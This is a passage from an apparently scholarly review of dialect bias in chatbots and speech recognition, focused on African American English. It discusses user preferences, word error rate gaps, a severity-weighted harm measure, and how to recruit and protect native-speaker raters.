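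Few participants made this objection without prompting. Basoah and colleagues classified only 1.4 per cent of AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE agent disrespectful. The students also liked the African American voice, which is evidence against a general objection to machines that sound Black. However, a voice modelled on a real Black speaker may feel less like an imitation than text does. None of these experiments tested the objection directly by showing people the same well-written AAE and varying only what they knew about its makers.

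The setting may matter more than the speaker's identity. AAE speakers who code-switch between work and home may expect a chatbot to do the same. AAE from a chatbot that gives medical advice would then seem overfamiliar, as it might from a doctor the patient has never met. Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations, including a customer-service chat, an educational avatar, emails and text messages. Participants likewise leaned towards SAE in formal situations and were more open to AAE in casual ones. In the ratings by Finch and colleagues, SAE's lead was among its largest on suitability for the role.

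The survey asked about imagined situations, and the experiments did little to test the effect of real ones. Basoah and colleagues used only a quiz, a task where people want a plain answer. Finch and colleagues included companionship among their five settings, but their main scores are averages over all five. If setting is the main reason for the objection, AAE should score much higher in a chat with a companion than in one with a doctor.

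People may also prefer SAE because they have learned to associate it with intelligence. Computers have used SAE for as long as most people can remember, which has reinforced that association. One participant said that the SAE agent "sounds like an intelligent being", while the AAE agent sounded as though it didn't "know how to speak proper English". Another thought that the SAE agent sounded like "an actual AI". Someone with these associations could distrust AAE from a machine even if the AAE was flawless, the maker was Black and the conversation was casual.

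Basoah and colleagues attribute the preference for SAE mainly to the agent's failure to use AAE naturally or respectfully, but their counts are at least as much evidence for the influence of setting and prestige. Of the comments from AAE speakers, 78 said the SAE agent was easy to understand, 58 mentioned its formality and 27 called it reliable. About 17 comments (3.4 per cent) complained that the AAE agent was unnatural. The praise for the SAE agent's clarity is surprising, because the researchers had admitted only people who were confident that they understood AAE and used it frequently. Some may have found the respelled words hard to read, and others may have called the SAE agent clear because they considered its English correct.

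If the preference for SAE depends on setting, it should shrink or disappear in casual conversation, but if it comes from learned prestige, it should persist. The survey supports the setting explanation, though people don't always react to a real reply as they expect to. Results for the African American voice are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the prestige theory, since accents carry stigma too. The students may have valued SAE grammar while enjoying a voice that sounded familiar. Finch and colleagues suggest that preferences could change as people get used to chatbots that speak other varieties. Ratings can't settle the moral question of whether a preference shaped by prejudice should count against AAE in the meantime.

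The Queer slang results may help to separate the explanations. That group also had reason to complain about outsiders and unsuitable settings, and some did. One person said there is "a time and a place" for slang, and another felt the agent was mocking LGBTQ+ people. Yet 156 of the group's comments expressed pleasure, compared with 21 from AAE speakers about their agent. One Queer slang user wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Basoah and colleagues point out that people often learn AAE at home as their first language, while most people pick up Queer slang later. An imitation of AAE may therefore feel more personal. AAE speakers are also more used to hearing that their grammar is wrong.

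The agents differed in more than dialect. The slang agent complimented people and left the rest of its sentence in SAE, while the AAE agent dropped some of the SAE agent's politeness, saying "I'm wit it" where the SAE agent said "I'd be happy to help you with that". Participants could have preferred the more courteous agent in each case.

### Letting users decide

In the survey by Sandoval and colleagues, participants chose one of five options for each situation: the system should always use SAE, always use AAE, detect and match the user's variety, or provide a switch, or they had no preference. SAE and the switch were generally the most popular choices. More people chose SAE for email, and automatic matching was more acceptable for text messages.

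Sandoval and colleagues take this as evidence that Black Americans want at least the option of AAE. That is a fair reading, but a person can want the option without wanting to use it. They might want other people to have it, or might resent a company that made the decision for everyone. The survey supports offering AAE but doesn't show how many people would turn it on.

Email and text messages also differ from the other situations because the system is finishing the user's own sentence. The charge of appropriation is weaker there, since an AAE speaker who begins a text in AAE and accepts an ending in AAE is still using their own dialect. The experiments on chatbot replies provide little evidence about this use.

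De Timmerman and colleagues argue that people should not have to ask a model to use their dialect, because this would put the burden of securing equal treatment on people whom these systems already disadvantage. They say a model should instead respond to the conversation without special instructions. This is a reasonable complaint about a chatbot that must be told to use the dialect in every conversation, but it is less persuasive as an argument for automatic matching, since many of the people in the survey did not want that either.

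Automatic matching can also go wrong for SAE users. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on preference data that included examples rewarding replies in AAE and Singlish. The model's replies changed little until these examples made up a third of the training pairs, at which point it also began using dialect features in replies to SAE users. In replies to Singlish, it used up to nine times as many of the trained features per word as the user had, but in replies to AAE it still used fewer than half as many as the user.

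They then tried a more careful method, which rewards a reply for using about as much dialect as the user does. It penalises replies that use too little or too much, and any use of dialect in replies to SAE users. In a small open model, this increased matching without a detectable rise in dialect for SAE users. The method would at least prevent a chatbot from greeting someone in AAE before they had used any. But it can't determine whether a person who writes in AAE wants replies in AAE, and Kou and colleagues leave that decision to the speakers. A saved setting would let people make the decision once, although the system would still have to start in one variety or the other.

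## Why an error rate does not measure perceived harm

Counting a system's errors costs much less than asking people how the errors made them feel, but the count does not measure harm. Although it can show which users get worse service, it gives an error that nobody minds the same weight as one that a user takes as an insult. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm. The clearest example comes from speech recognition, which has a standard measure of error.

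### What word error rate counts

Word error rate (WER) compares a program's transcript of a recording with a person's transcript of the same recording:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the program replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose an AAE speaker says "He be missing the bus" and the program writes "He missed the bus". It has left out "be" and replaced "missing" with "missed", so the WER is 2/5, or 0.4. A perfect transcript scores 0. The score can exceed 1 if the program adds many words.

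Now suppose the program gets only one word wrong. It might write "He be missing that bus", which hardly matters, or "He'll be missing the bus", which changes a habit into a prediction. The word error rate is 0.2 in both cases.

In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out that word error rate does not distinguish between types of error or identify their linguistic causes. They added a second measure, based on individual sounds, which can link an error to a feature of the speaker's accent, as when a program writes "cot" for "caught". The second measure helps an engineer find the cause of an error, but it doesn't measure whether the speaker minded.

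Word error rate (WER) doesn't apply to chatbots because a message has no single correct reply. Developers can instead measure the share of replies that fail a test, such as whether they answer a question correctly. This rate doesn't measure perceived harm either, since a wrong date and a mocking imitation of the user each count as one failure.

### How large the gap is now

The best-known figures on race and speech recognition come from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They used programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft to transcribe interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

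Those averages understate how often the transcripts were unusable. If a transcript with a WER above 0.5 is unusable, the programs failed on 23 per cent of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6 per cent of the white speakers' clips.

Dialect seems to explain part of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues counted AAE features in 150 of the clips, which came from three places. Speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest, and their median WER was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. Speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, used four times as many features per word as those in Rochester, and their median WER was 0.38.

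However, the recordings of Black and white speakers came from different collections. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024), which compares the same AAE collection with another collection, cautions that recording quality and transcription practices may contribute to differences in WER. Koenecke and colleagues found an equally large gap when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so differences in wording do not explain that gap, but differences in microphones still could.

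The most useful comparison for newer systems is *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open-weight models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest WER of seven ethnic groups in all nine models. The table compares two of these models with the 2020 averages.

| Source | System | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
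|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Average of five commercial programs | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

The older and newer rows are not strictly comparable. People reading a prompt have little opportunity to use AAE grammar, and they probably speak more carefully than in an interview, so errors may have fallen partly because the material was easier. The newer models are also not the commercial programs that Koenecke and colleagues tested.

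Of the two newer models, Qwen3-ASR makes fewer errors for Black speakers than Whisper does, but it makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Whisper's error rates for the two groups are almost equal. Wav2Vec2, an older model, had the smallest relative gap between its best- and worst-served groups, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6 per cent. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the ratio between groups.

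Neither figure predicts how people will feel. Fewer errors should offend people less often, but people also compare themselves with others. One participant in the survey by Liang and Wassink said that most people have no problem with voice technology and asked, "why am I the only one struggling with this". This feeling of being the only one could grow as errors become rarer for everyone else.

An overall error rate can improve while one group's service gets worse. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) pruned a speech recogniser, removing layers of its neural network to reduce the computation it needs. Without the top two of 32 layers, the overall WER fell from 21.6 to 21.1 per cent, but for Black speakers it rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. They were the only ethnic group with a statistically significant rise.

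Reporting WER by group would solve that problem, but a low WER could still depend on users switching to SAE to be understood.

Researchers have seldom studied errors and users' feelings together. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on speech and language technology for AAE speakers and similar groups. Thirty-one were technical papers, which mostly measured disparities. Another 11 were human-computer interaction papers, and most of these described users' experiences without quantifying the disparities. The reviewers want developers to assess trust and microaggressions as well as word error rate. In a rare experiment that controlled the errors and measured people's reactions, Wenzel and colleagues found that the same errors affected Black participants more than white participants.

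### Hurt feelings and changed beliefs

To measure harm directly, researchers have to decide which effects on people to look for. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of harm in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. Experiential harm is a negative feeling that a person reports, such as being upset or ashamed. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. A caricature of AAE might insult an AAE speaker without changing anybody's opinion, or an SAE speaker might enjoy it and then think less of AAE speakers.

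Their studies concern gender and image search, not dialect, so they can only suggest what to expect from dialect speakers. The researchers first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with women or men. Only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks, were considered stereotyped by more than half of the people asked about them. Earlier researchers had treated it as a stereotype when a program wrongly detected keyboards in photos of men, but nobody in this study chose keyboards, which suggests that experts can misjudge what other people consider a stereotype.

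#### Looking for pragmatic harm

In Study 3a, 600 people saw a page of image-search results and imagined that it came from their own phone. For some, the results for "oven" wrongly included three pictures of women without an oven, an error that reinforces a stereotype. For others, the three wrong pictures showed men, which violates the stereotype. A third group saw the pictures of women as wrong results for "bowl", a neutral object. The researchers also ran a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

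Participants then labelled other pictures and answered questions such as who uses ovens more and how competent women are. If the stereotyped errors had done pragmatic harm, people who saw them should have given more stereotyped answers. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons.

However, one page of search results is a weak test. Most participants must have met the idea that women belong in the kitchen many times before, so three more pictures could add little. Wang and colleagues think such effects are too diffuse and slow to appear in a short experiment. Small effects can still matter. Chien and Danks (2024) point out in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that a slight drop in people's likelihood of applying for a job may call for action when it occurs across a whole group, even if it may not when it affects only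 one person.

#### Looking for experiential harm

In Study 3b, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 ("not at all") to 9 ("extremely"). Errors that reinforced a stereotype scored 0.62 points higher on average than neutral ones. The difference was 1.06 points among women. It was 0.18 among men, which could be due to chance. Women and men rated the same errors, so no error rate could have shown this difference between them.

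Study 4 used 60 objects and asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed each error would make them feel. Women again gave higher scores to errors that reinforced a stereotype, such as a program wrongly detecting a skirt on a woman, than to errors that violated one, such as wrongly detecting a skirt on a man. Their scores differed by 0.25 points, while men scored the stereotype-reinforcing errors 0.34 points lower than the others. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the overall difference was only 0.04 points. Someone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the type of error made no difference to anyone.

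What upset men was mainly clothing and cosmetics. For objects that people don't wear, men rated the two kinds of error about the same.

These differences are modest on a ten-point scale, and participants were rating survey examples, not mistakes in their own photo albums. If dialect works similarly, an error that fits a stereotype about AAE speakers should hurt them more than an unrelated error. For example, the stay in juvenile detention that ChatGPT invented would be worse than a wrong date, even if each counted as one translation error. This prediction needs to be tested with dialect speakers.

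### Combining frequency and severity

A simple calculation can take account of both how often errors happen and how much they hurt. Let

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + ...

with one term for each type of error. Here p is the share of replies that contain the error and s is the average severity that people report for it, with 0 meaning no harm.

In an invented example, system A makes 10 mild errors in every 100 replies, each with a severity of 1. System B makes only four, but they mock the user's dialect and each has a severity of 4. The total harm is 10 × 1 = 10 for A and 4 × 4 = 16 for B, so B does 60 per cent more harm with fewer than half as many errors.

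B is worse only if people score a mocking error as more than 2.5 times as severe as a mild one. A developer who chooses B for its lower error rate assumes that they don't, probably without having asked anyone.

The same method can explain a gap between groups. Suppose AAE speakers get errors in 10 per cent of replies, with an average severity of 3, and SAE speakers get them in 5 per cent, with an average severity of 1.

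| Group | Error rate (p) | Severity (s) | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE speakers | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| SAE speakers | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Gap | | | 0.25 |

If the developer halves the error rate for AAE speakers, both groups get errors in 5 per cent of replies. H for AAE speakers falls to 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which is still 0.10 higher than for SAE speakers. An audit of error rates would now find the system fair. To close the gap through error rates alone, the developer would have to cut the rate for AAE speakers to about 1.7 per cent, a third of the rate for SAE speakers.

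In symbols, the original gap is

(p_AAE − p_SAE) × s_AAE + p_SAE × (s_AAE − s_SAE) = 0.15 + 0.10

The 0.15 comes from AAE speakers' greater exposure to errors and the 0.10 from the greater severity of those errors. The gap can also be split another way. If the developer left the error rates alone and made the AAE speakers' errors as mild as everyone else's, the gap would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, so severity would seem to account for 0.20. The two figures for severity differ because the extra errors AAE speakers get are also more hurtful. Each figure correctly predicts the effect of one particular repair, but neither is the true share of the gap that severity causes.

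H also treats ten errors that reach one person as equal to one error for each of ten people, although the tenth error may hurt someone much more than the first, or much less if they have stopped caring. It also treats the steps on the severity scale as equal. Raters who score a mocking reply 4 and a clumsy one 1 may mean only that the mocking reply is worse, not that it is as bad as four clumsy ones.

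An error rate may miss some harm because nobody has listed it as an error. A cheerful story about an African American man who escapes poverty through basketball could pass every check for accuracy and tone. Also, if the people a system offends most stop using it, the average severity of harm among the remaining users will fall, and the developer may think the system has improved. Chien and Danks list this survivorship bias among the problems with surveying users, along with the bias that arises when some users don't answer.

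H cannot replace the error rate either. A wrongly transcribed dose in a medical dictation could injure a patient without offending anyone. Developers need to know about both kinds of damage, and a combined score would not show which one they had reduced.

### Whether reported offence settles the matter

The values of s come from what people report, and researchers disagree about how much authority a report of offence should have as a measure of harm.

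#### Taking people at their word

One answer is that the reported offence is itself the harm. On this view, if an AAE speaker finds a reply demeaning, it was demeaning, and the developer has no standing to disagree. This works well for experiential harm, which is defined by how people say they feel. There is also a historical reason to accept it. Teachers and employers have long told AAE speakers that they are wrong about their own language, and a company that overruled their complaints would be doing the same. The result for keyboards is another reason not to rely on experts' intuitions.

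Counting only reported offence misses harm that people don't notice. Suppose a parent writes to a school about a boy, "He be missing the bus," meaning that he regularly misses it, and a writing assistant changes this to "He missed the bus". The parent sends the message without noticing the change. Nobody is offended, but the school now thinks that the boy missed the bus once. If the assistant does this to every AAE speaker, it also removes AAE from the writing of people who never chose to give it up.

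#### Harm that nobody notices

Chien and Danks argue that most definitions of representational harm focus on visible behaviour, such as insults or discrimination. They regard behaviour as only "diagnostic" of the harm, as a symptom is of a disease. They locate the harm in a damaging change to a person's thoughts or feelings, which the person need not be aware of. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list of men. A girl who reads the list may take no offence but become a little less likely to imagine a career in the sport.

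Corvi and colleagues hold that the harm occurs as soon as the system generates the output, so even a caricature that nobody reads would be harmful. On Chien and Danks's account, it would do no harm because it would not have changed anyone's mind.

Both accounts can explain what is wrong with the unnoticed edit to the parent's message, at least if the edit affects how someone thinks about AAE. They also explain why user reports are a poor way to find erasure. Corvi and colleagues note that erasure is especially hard to identify because it often consists of something missing. Readers can't point to a sentence the system never wrote, as they could to an insulting word. Counting dialect features across many replies can give better evidence of this harm than complaints do. One SAE reply to an AAE message proves little, but GPT-3.5 kept 3 per cent of AAE features across dozens of replies, which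 shows a pattern.

An expert could call almost anything harmful, including the corrections to professional emails that some AAE speakers value, and dismiss the speakers' lack of concern as a failure to notice. A claim of unnoticed harm therefore needs evidence that something changed. Chien and Danks themselves criticise researchers who show that an output matches an existing inequality without making clear whether it worsens that inequality. Study 3a tested for a change in beliefs and found none, though the test was brief.

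Chien and Danks suggest adapting existing psychological questionnaires, including one on feelings of inadequacy, and having people complete them before and after using a system. This could show that someone had lost confidence even if they had no complaint about the software. But it would be hard to attribute the loss to particular conversations, especially if it took years to appear.

#### Reports as evidence

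A third view is that reports are evidence that researchers have to interpret. Wang and colleagues reached this view by considering the men who objected when lipstick or skirts were wrongly detected on men. They suggest that some of these men felt their masculinity was threatened, or disliked anything that reminded them of transgender people. If so, they argue, designers should give those objections less weight, even though this makes an exception to the principle that researchers should take people at their word.

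A similar case could easily arise with dialect. An AAE speaker might ask a chatbot to use AAE, and an SAE speaker who sees the reply might rate it as offensive because they consider it "bad English". If the developer counted that rating as harm like any other, prejudice against AAE would become a reason to remove AAE from the product.

Reports can also understate harm. Someone who blames themselves for a system's failures, as many of the people Liang and Wassink surveyed did, might rate a bad system leniently. Similarly, AAE speakers' preference for chatbots that use SAE may come from having learned to defer to the standard dialect.

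But the preference is also open to other interpretations, which is the main danger of the approach. Anyone who attributes it to learned deference is claiming to understand AAE speakers better than they understand themselves. A company could use the same reasoning to dismiss any complaint that would be expensive to fix. Wang and colleagues refer to epistemic injustice, which includes giving people's testimony less credit because of who they are. Speakers of stigmatised dialects are particularly exposed to it.

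An interpretation of this kind should therefore be tested separately. Wang and colleagues did not measure their participants' attitudes to masculinity or transgender people, so their explanation remains a guess. If it is correct, men with more hostile attitudes should report more offence at the lipstick. If deference makes dialect speakers too forgiving, those whose teachers corrected them most should give the mildest ratings to the same bad reply. But if such experiences "build up", as Wenzel suggests, those speakers should give the harshest ratings. Both effects may exist, in which case the ratings would show only which is stronger.

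Researchers can resolve much of the dispute by separating what a person felt from what a developer should do about it. A person's report is the best available evidence of the feeling, whatever caused it, so researchers have no good reason to adjust the score. The men in Study 4 may have been upset about the lipstick, but whether their distress is a reason to change the software is a moral question that researchers cannot answer with a rating scale. Similarly, a developer can record that some SAE speakers found AAE replies offensive and still keep AAE for the people who ask for it.

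## Choosing the raters and the material for a human evaluation

If people's own reports are the best evidence of perceived harm, a study's results depend on who the raters are and what they read. Researchers have to decide who counts as a native speaker, where the dialect text comes from, whether raters judge replies addressed to them or to strangers, and whom to compare the raters with. A bad choice on any of these can produce a false difference between groups or hide a real one.

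### Who counts as a native speaker

A native-speaker rater is someone who grew up with a variety or habitually uses it. No list of such people exists, so researchers screen volunteers, and each common screening method leads to its own kinds of error.

| Screening method | Can wrongly admit | Can wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | People who overrate or invent their fluency | Speakers who regard their dialect as "bad English" and won't claim it |
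| Ethnicity filter | Members of the group who don't speak the dialect | Speakers from other groups |
| Question about frequency of use | People who have picked up some popular slang | People who grew up with the dialect but now suppress it |
| Dialect quiz | Outsiders who have studied the grammar | Speakers whose region or generation lacks the features in the quiz |

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 self-identified AAE speakers to rewrite reasoning problems. They deliberately did not test whether the speakers knew the dialect, because dialects and their speakers have no definite boundaries. The speakers checked and edited one another's work, which can expose someone who doesn't speak the dialect, but only if most of the others do. A commercial vendor recruited the speakers, and the researchers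 acknowledge that they did not fully control how.

For their experiment with two agents, Basoah and colleagues used an ethnicity filter on Prolific to find Black Americans, then screened them with questions about AAE, including how likely they were to use certain phrases. The filter excluded AAE speakers who aren't Black, which is reasonable in a study of whether a machine's AAE feels like appropriation but harder to justify in a study of whether a chatbot understands AAE.

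Screening questions needn't give away the subject of a study if they cover several varieties at once.

A dialect quiz is harder to fake than a self-description. For *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) needed dialect speakers to check prompts for image generators. Volunteers named their dialect, then marked ten short excerpts, such as "It's only five mile away", as acceptable or not. The quiz matched each person to at most one dialect, and the researchers admitted only those whose match agreed with the dialect they had named. Allowing only one match is a problem for anyone who speaks two dialects. In the quiz instructions, the researchers acknowledge that people may speak two and suggest imagining a conversation with one particular group.

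A quiz's answer key can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues adapted their quiz from a project that takes its grammar rules from eWAVE, an online atlas of grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. Linguists and native speakers working on *DialectLLM* rated how common those features are, and their ratings matched the atlas for only 34 per cent of features on average, and for 41 per cent in Nigerian English. Some of the mismatches may be slight, since the scale had four steps. But a quiz with an outdated key would turn away people who speak the dialect as it is now.

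A safer procedure is to ask people what they speak, where they grew up and with whom they used the dialect, then have other speakers read a short sample of their writing. The readers should look for impostors rather than grade how much dialect the sample contains. Lin and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that their writers could not easily use an AI assistant. A short phone call would be a stronger check.

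### Differences within a dialect

A panel of native speakers may still represent only a small part of a community. The three native AAE speakers who checked the tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* came from the West Coast and from the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, with none from the South. Region affects grammar as well as vocabulary. In "Marcus steady trying to get with Erica", "steady" means he keeps at it, a use linguists first studied in Black communities in California. A rater from elsewhere might think a chatbot had invented it.

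Raters' age and class matter too. Lin and colleagues hired 13 writers, 11 of whom gave details about themselves. All 11 were between 23 and 35 and had degrees, and nine were men. A panel like this might think a chatbot's slang harmless when an older customer would find it insolent. People who have lost out on jobs because of their English may also hear condescension that graduates miss.

*DialectLLM* told its annotators to judge what is usual in their country and to set aside their own habits. That makes sense for an inventory of grammar, but in a study of harm it would lead raters to guess at other people's feelings. Raters should instead report their own reactions, and researchers should get a range of reactions by recruiting different kinds of people.

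Some of those people are hard to reach through recruitment platforms. Zhou and colleagues found their 17 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Eight lived in North America, six in Asia, three in Europe and none in Africa. Because of Prolific's restrictions, the Nigerian raters in the study by Fleisig and colleagues lived abroad. *DialectLLM* used a professional annotation firm to find three annotators for Nigerian English, one each from the Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa ethnic groups. A firm can reach people whom the platforms miss, but it costs more, and the researchers see less of how it chooses them.

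### Pay and the burden of reading insults

Basoah and colleagues set pay at about $15 an hour, as did Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues based that rate on an estimate of 12 seconds per item, or five cents an item, so a careful rater who needed 24 seconds would earn $7.50 an hour. Paying by the item rewards haste, and condescension takes longer to judge than the meaning of a word, so paying by time is better for a study of harm.

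Rating demeaning replies can also hurt the raters, because they are the people being demeaned and they read one such reply after another. Lin and colleagues used a consent form that warned of possible discomfort and explained the right to leave, although their material was mostly mathematics and logic. Zhou and colleagues encouraged breaks and asked people not to work for more than two hours at a stretch.

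Raters of demeaning text need at least as much protection. They should be able to skip any reply, or stop, without losing pay. Researchers can mix bad replies with ordinary ones and limit how many bad ones each person sees. They should also record every skip, because people are most likely to skip the worst replies. If the analysis ignores skips, the most harmful chatbot could receive a misleadingly good average rating.

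### Real, rewritten and machine-made dialect

Researchers need messages for the chatbot to answer. Text that people wrote for their own purposes is the most authentic, but they seldom wrote it to a chatbot, and it has no version in the standard dialect for comparison. Researchers also may not know who wrote it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses tweets from a collection whose compilers inferred each writer's race partly from the writer's location.

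A program can produce matched pairs with little manual work. *VALUE* (2022) introduced 11 new rules for turning SAE into AAE. Because researchers can apply the rules separately, they can identify which features cause a model trouble. More recent work uses a language model instead. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) converted 2,850 multiple-choice questions by giving a model a list of AAE features and an instruction to sound natural. One listed feature was dropping the possessive ending, which turns "Rolanda's bed" into "Rolanda bed".

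The results can be bizarre. *DialectLLM* includes a passage in which Multi-VALUE, a later rule-based program, deleted the word "locals" from advice about restaurants with full parking lots, leaving "that's usually a good sign that eats there regularly". Another system combined rules with a language model and gave an Irish user the line "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic.

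Lin and colleagues compared models' accuracy on AAE written by speakers and AAE generated by rules. AAE speakers rewrote 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Across all the models tested, average accuracy fell from 59.7 per cent on the standard versions to 52.9 per cent on the AAE ones. The researchers then used rules to generate AAE at four densities and tested five of the models on it. Accuracy generally fell as the AAE became denser, but even the densest version caused a much smaller drop than the speakers' rewrites in every model except Phi-3 Mini, a small one. A developer who tested only synthetic AAE would therefore usually overestimate a model's accuracy on AAE written by speakers.

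Speakers who rewrite material in their dialect change whole phrases. One speaker changed "encode the answer" to "wrap it up", which no rule about verb endings would produce. But rewriting can also change more than the dialect, because people who have to perform their dialect may overdo it. The instructions allowed fillers, and one speaker added "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?" to a programming request. Another rewrite used "John be missin'" in a question about money for a school trip, although habitual "be" describes something that happens regularly and this was a single shortfall.

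Some rewrites may also have introduced errors into the problems. In one, a man sells four fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, then sells "15 more boxes" on Sunday than on Saturday. Read literally, the two statements contradict each other, yet Lin and colleagues present GPT-4o's confusion as a failure of reasoning. If the checks missed many errors like this, part of the drop is unrelated to AAE.

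The finding concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that synthetic dialect also understates perceived harm. Synthetic dialect might even exaggerate the harm, because a rater who reads a crude imitation of a customer from their own community may be annoyed before reaching the chatbot's reply.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by describing a situation to speakers instead of giving them a sentence. The speakers write what they would send, and someone then writes the standard version from that. Other speakers should check the result even when the wording seems safe. Zhou and colleagues took their dialect words from dictionaries, yet their raters rejected 35.9 per cent of 6,552 proposed prompts because the meaning didn't match or was ambiguous. The instructions to raters gave the example of "A woman playing football", which an American would picture differently from a British speaker.

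### The sender and the bystander

Somebody who reads a stranger's exchange with a chatbot is a bystander. Like the raters in the study by Fleisig and colleagues, bystanders have to guess what the sender meant, and they may take less offence. But they can all rate the same reply, which makes it easy to compare two versions of a chatbot.

Some experiments, including those by Basoah and colleagues and by Wenzel and colleagues, put the participant in the conversation but fix the replies in advance, so they can't show how a real system would respond to the participant's own dialect.

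Live conversation does show this, but inefficiently. Suppose a chatbot gives a demeaning reply to one message in 50, independently each time. The chance that someone who sends ten messages sees at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

More than four in five participants would see nothing demeaning, and the rest would each see something different. Live conversation is worth using when harm may build up over several turns, or when researchers want to see what people do after a failure, such as rephrasing, switching to the standard variety or giving up. It is a poor way to find out which of two chatbots writes more condescending replies.

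A cheaper alternative uses two sessions. Participants write their messages in the first session and rate the replies some days later in the second. They still know what they meant, and the gap gives researchers time to prepare different replies to the same message and remove any that are too harmful to show.

### The comparison group

Suppose Nigerian raters give a chatbot's replies to Nigerian English an average of 2.6 out of 5 for condescension. The chatbot may be condescending to everyone, so researchers also need its replies to the same requests in a standard variety, with the same tone and punctuation. Speakers of that variety should rate those replies, because the aim is to compare what each group of users experiences.

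Suppose British raters give the replies to Standard British English 1.7. The difference of 0.9 could arise because the chatbot wrote worse replies to Nigerian English or because Nigerians and Britons judge replies differently. To separate the two, the researchers can have Nigerian raters score the replies to the standard messages as well. If they give those replies 2.2, then

2.6 − 1.7 = (2.6 − 2.2) + (2.2 − 1.7) = 0.4 + 0.5

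The 0.4 comes from the same people judging replies to two versions of a message, so it reflects the effect of the dialect. The 0.5 comes from different people judging identical exchanges, so it combines differences in how people use the scale with differences in how much condescension hurts them. In this example, a developer who made the chatbot answer both versions equally well would remove less than half of the gap.

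### Whether anyone else can do the rating

Some tasks don't need native speakers, who are expensive to find. Once dialect speakers had confirmed that "brinjal" is Indian English for "eggplant", Zhou and colleagues could ask anyone whether a picture showed an eggplant. Similarly, a company doesn't need a Nigerian to check whether a chatbot quoted the right delivery date. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an automatic score did almost as well as human raters. Across the models, its estimates of how much dialect reduced performance correlated at 0.968 with theirs.

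Judging tone is different. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how three African American AAE speakers, nine people who didn't speak AAE, and several language models labeled emotions such as anger, joy and love in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half the tweets were dense in AAE features. The labels from the four most accurate models mostly agreed more with those from the non-speakers than with those from the AAE speakers, except about love. Features that involve swearing also affected the labels from the models and the non-speakers more than those from the AAE speakers.

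Dorn and colleagues treated the AAE speakers' labels as correct for the AAE-heavy tweets. By that standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, wrongly found anger in 60 per cent of the non-angry AAE-heavy tweets, compared with 25 per cent of the other non-angry tweets. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high for AAE-heavy tweets as for the others. Each AAE-heavy tweet had only one or two labels from AAE speakers, which is thin evidence for the correct answer. The direction of the error is still a warning to any company that scans chat logs for anger instead of asking customers how they feel.

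Language models also have trouble judging how well a text represents a dialect. *DialectLLM* used Claude Sonnet 4 to build automatic judges of spelling, vocabulary and grammar, and gave them human annotations for reference. It concluded that the judges were unreliable but published no figure for their agreement with native speakers. One fault was that a judge could abstain when a reply contained no relevant features, so a weak model that answered in Tagalog instead of Philippine English could escape a penalty.

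They did measure whether models can identify a dialect. The best models chose the correct national variety for a conversation from a set of options about 70 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 labelled Canadian English correctly in only 33 per cent of cases and labelled it American in 31 per cent. Current models may do better, since these date from 2025 and extra training greatly improved the accuracy of a small one.

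*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's judgements with people's. Two native or near-native speakers of each variety read pairs of replies, one from an ordinary chat model and one from a model trained on dialect text, and chose the more dialectal one. Microsoft's Phi-4 did the same task, with and without a list of the variety's features from eWAVE. The table gives the share of choices that went to the dialect-trained model, excluding the speakers' ties.

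| Variety | Speakers | Phi-4 | Phi-4 with feature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian English | 48% | 43% | 81% |
| Indian English | 84% | 71% | 96% |
| Northern British English | 87% | 32% | 60% |

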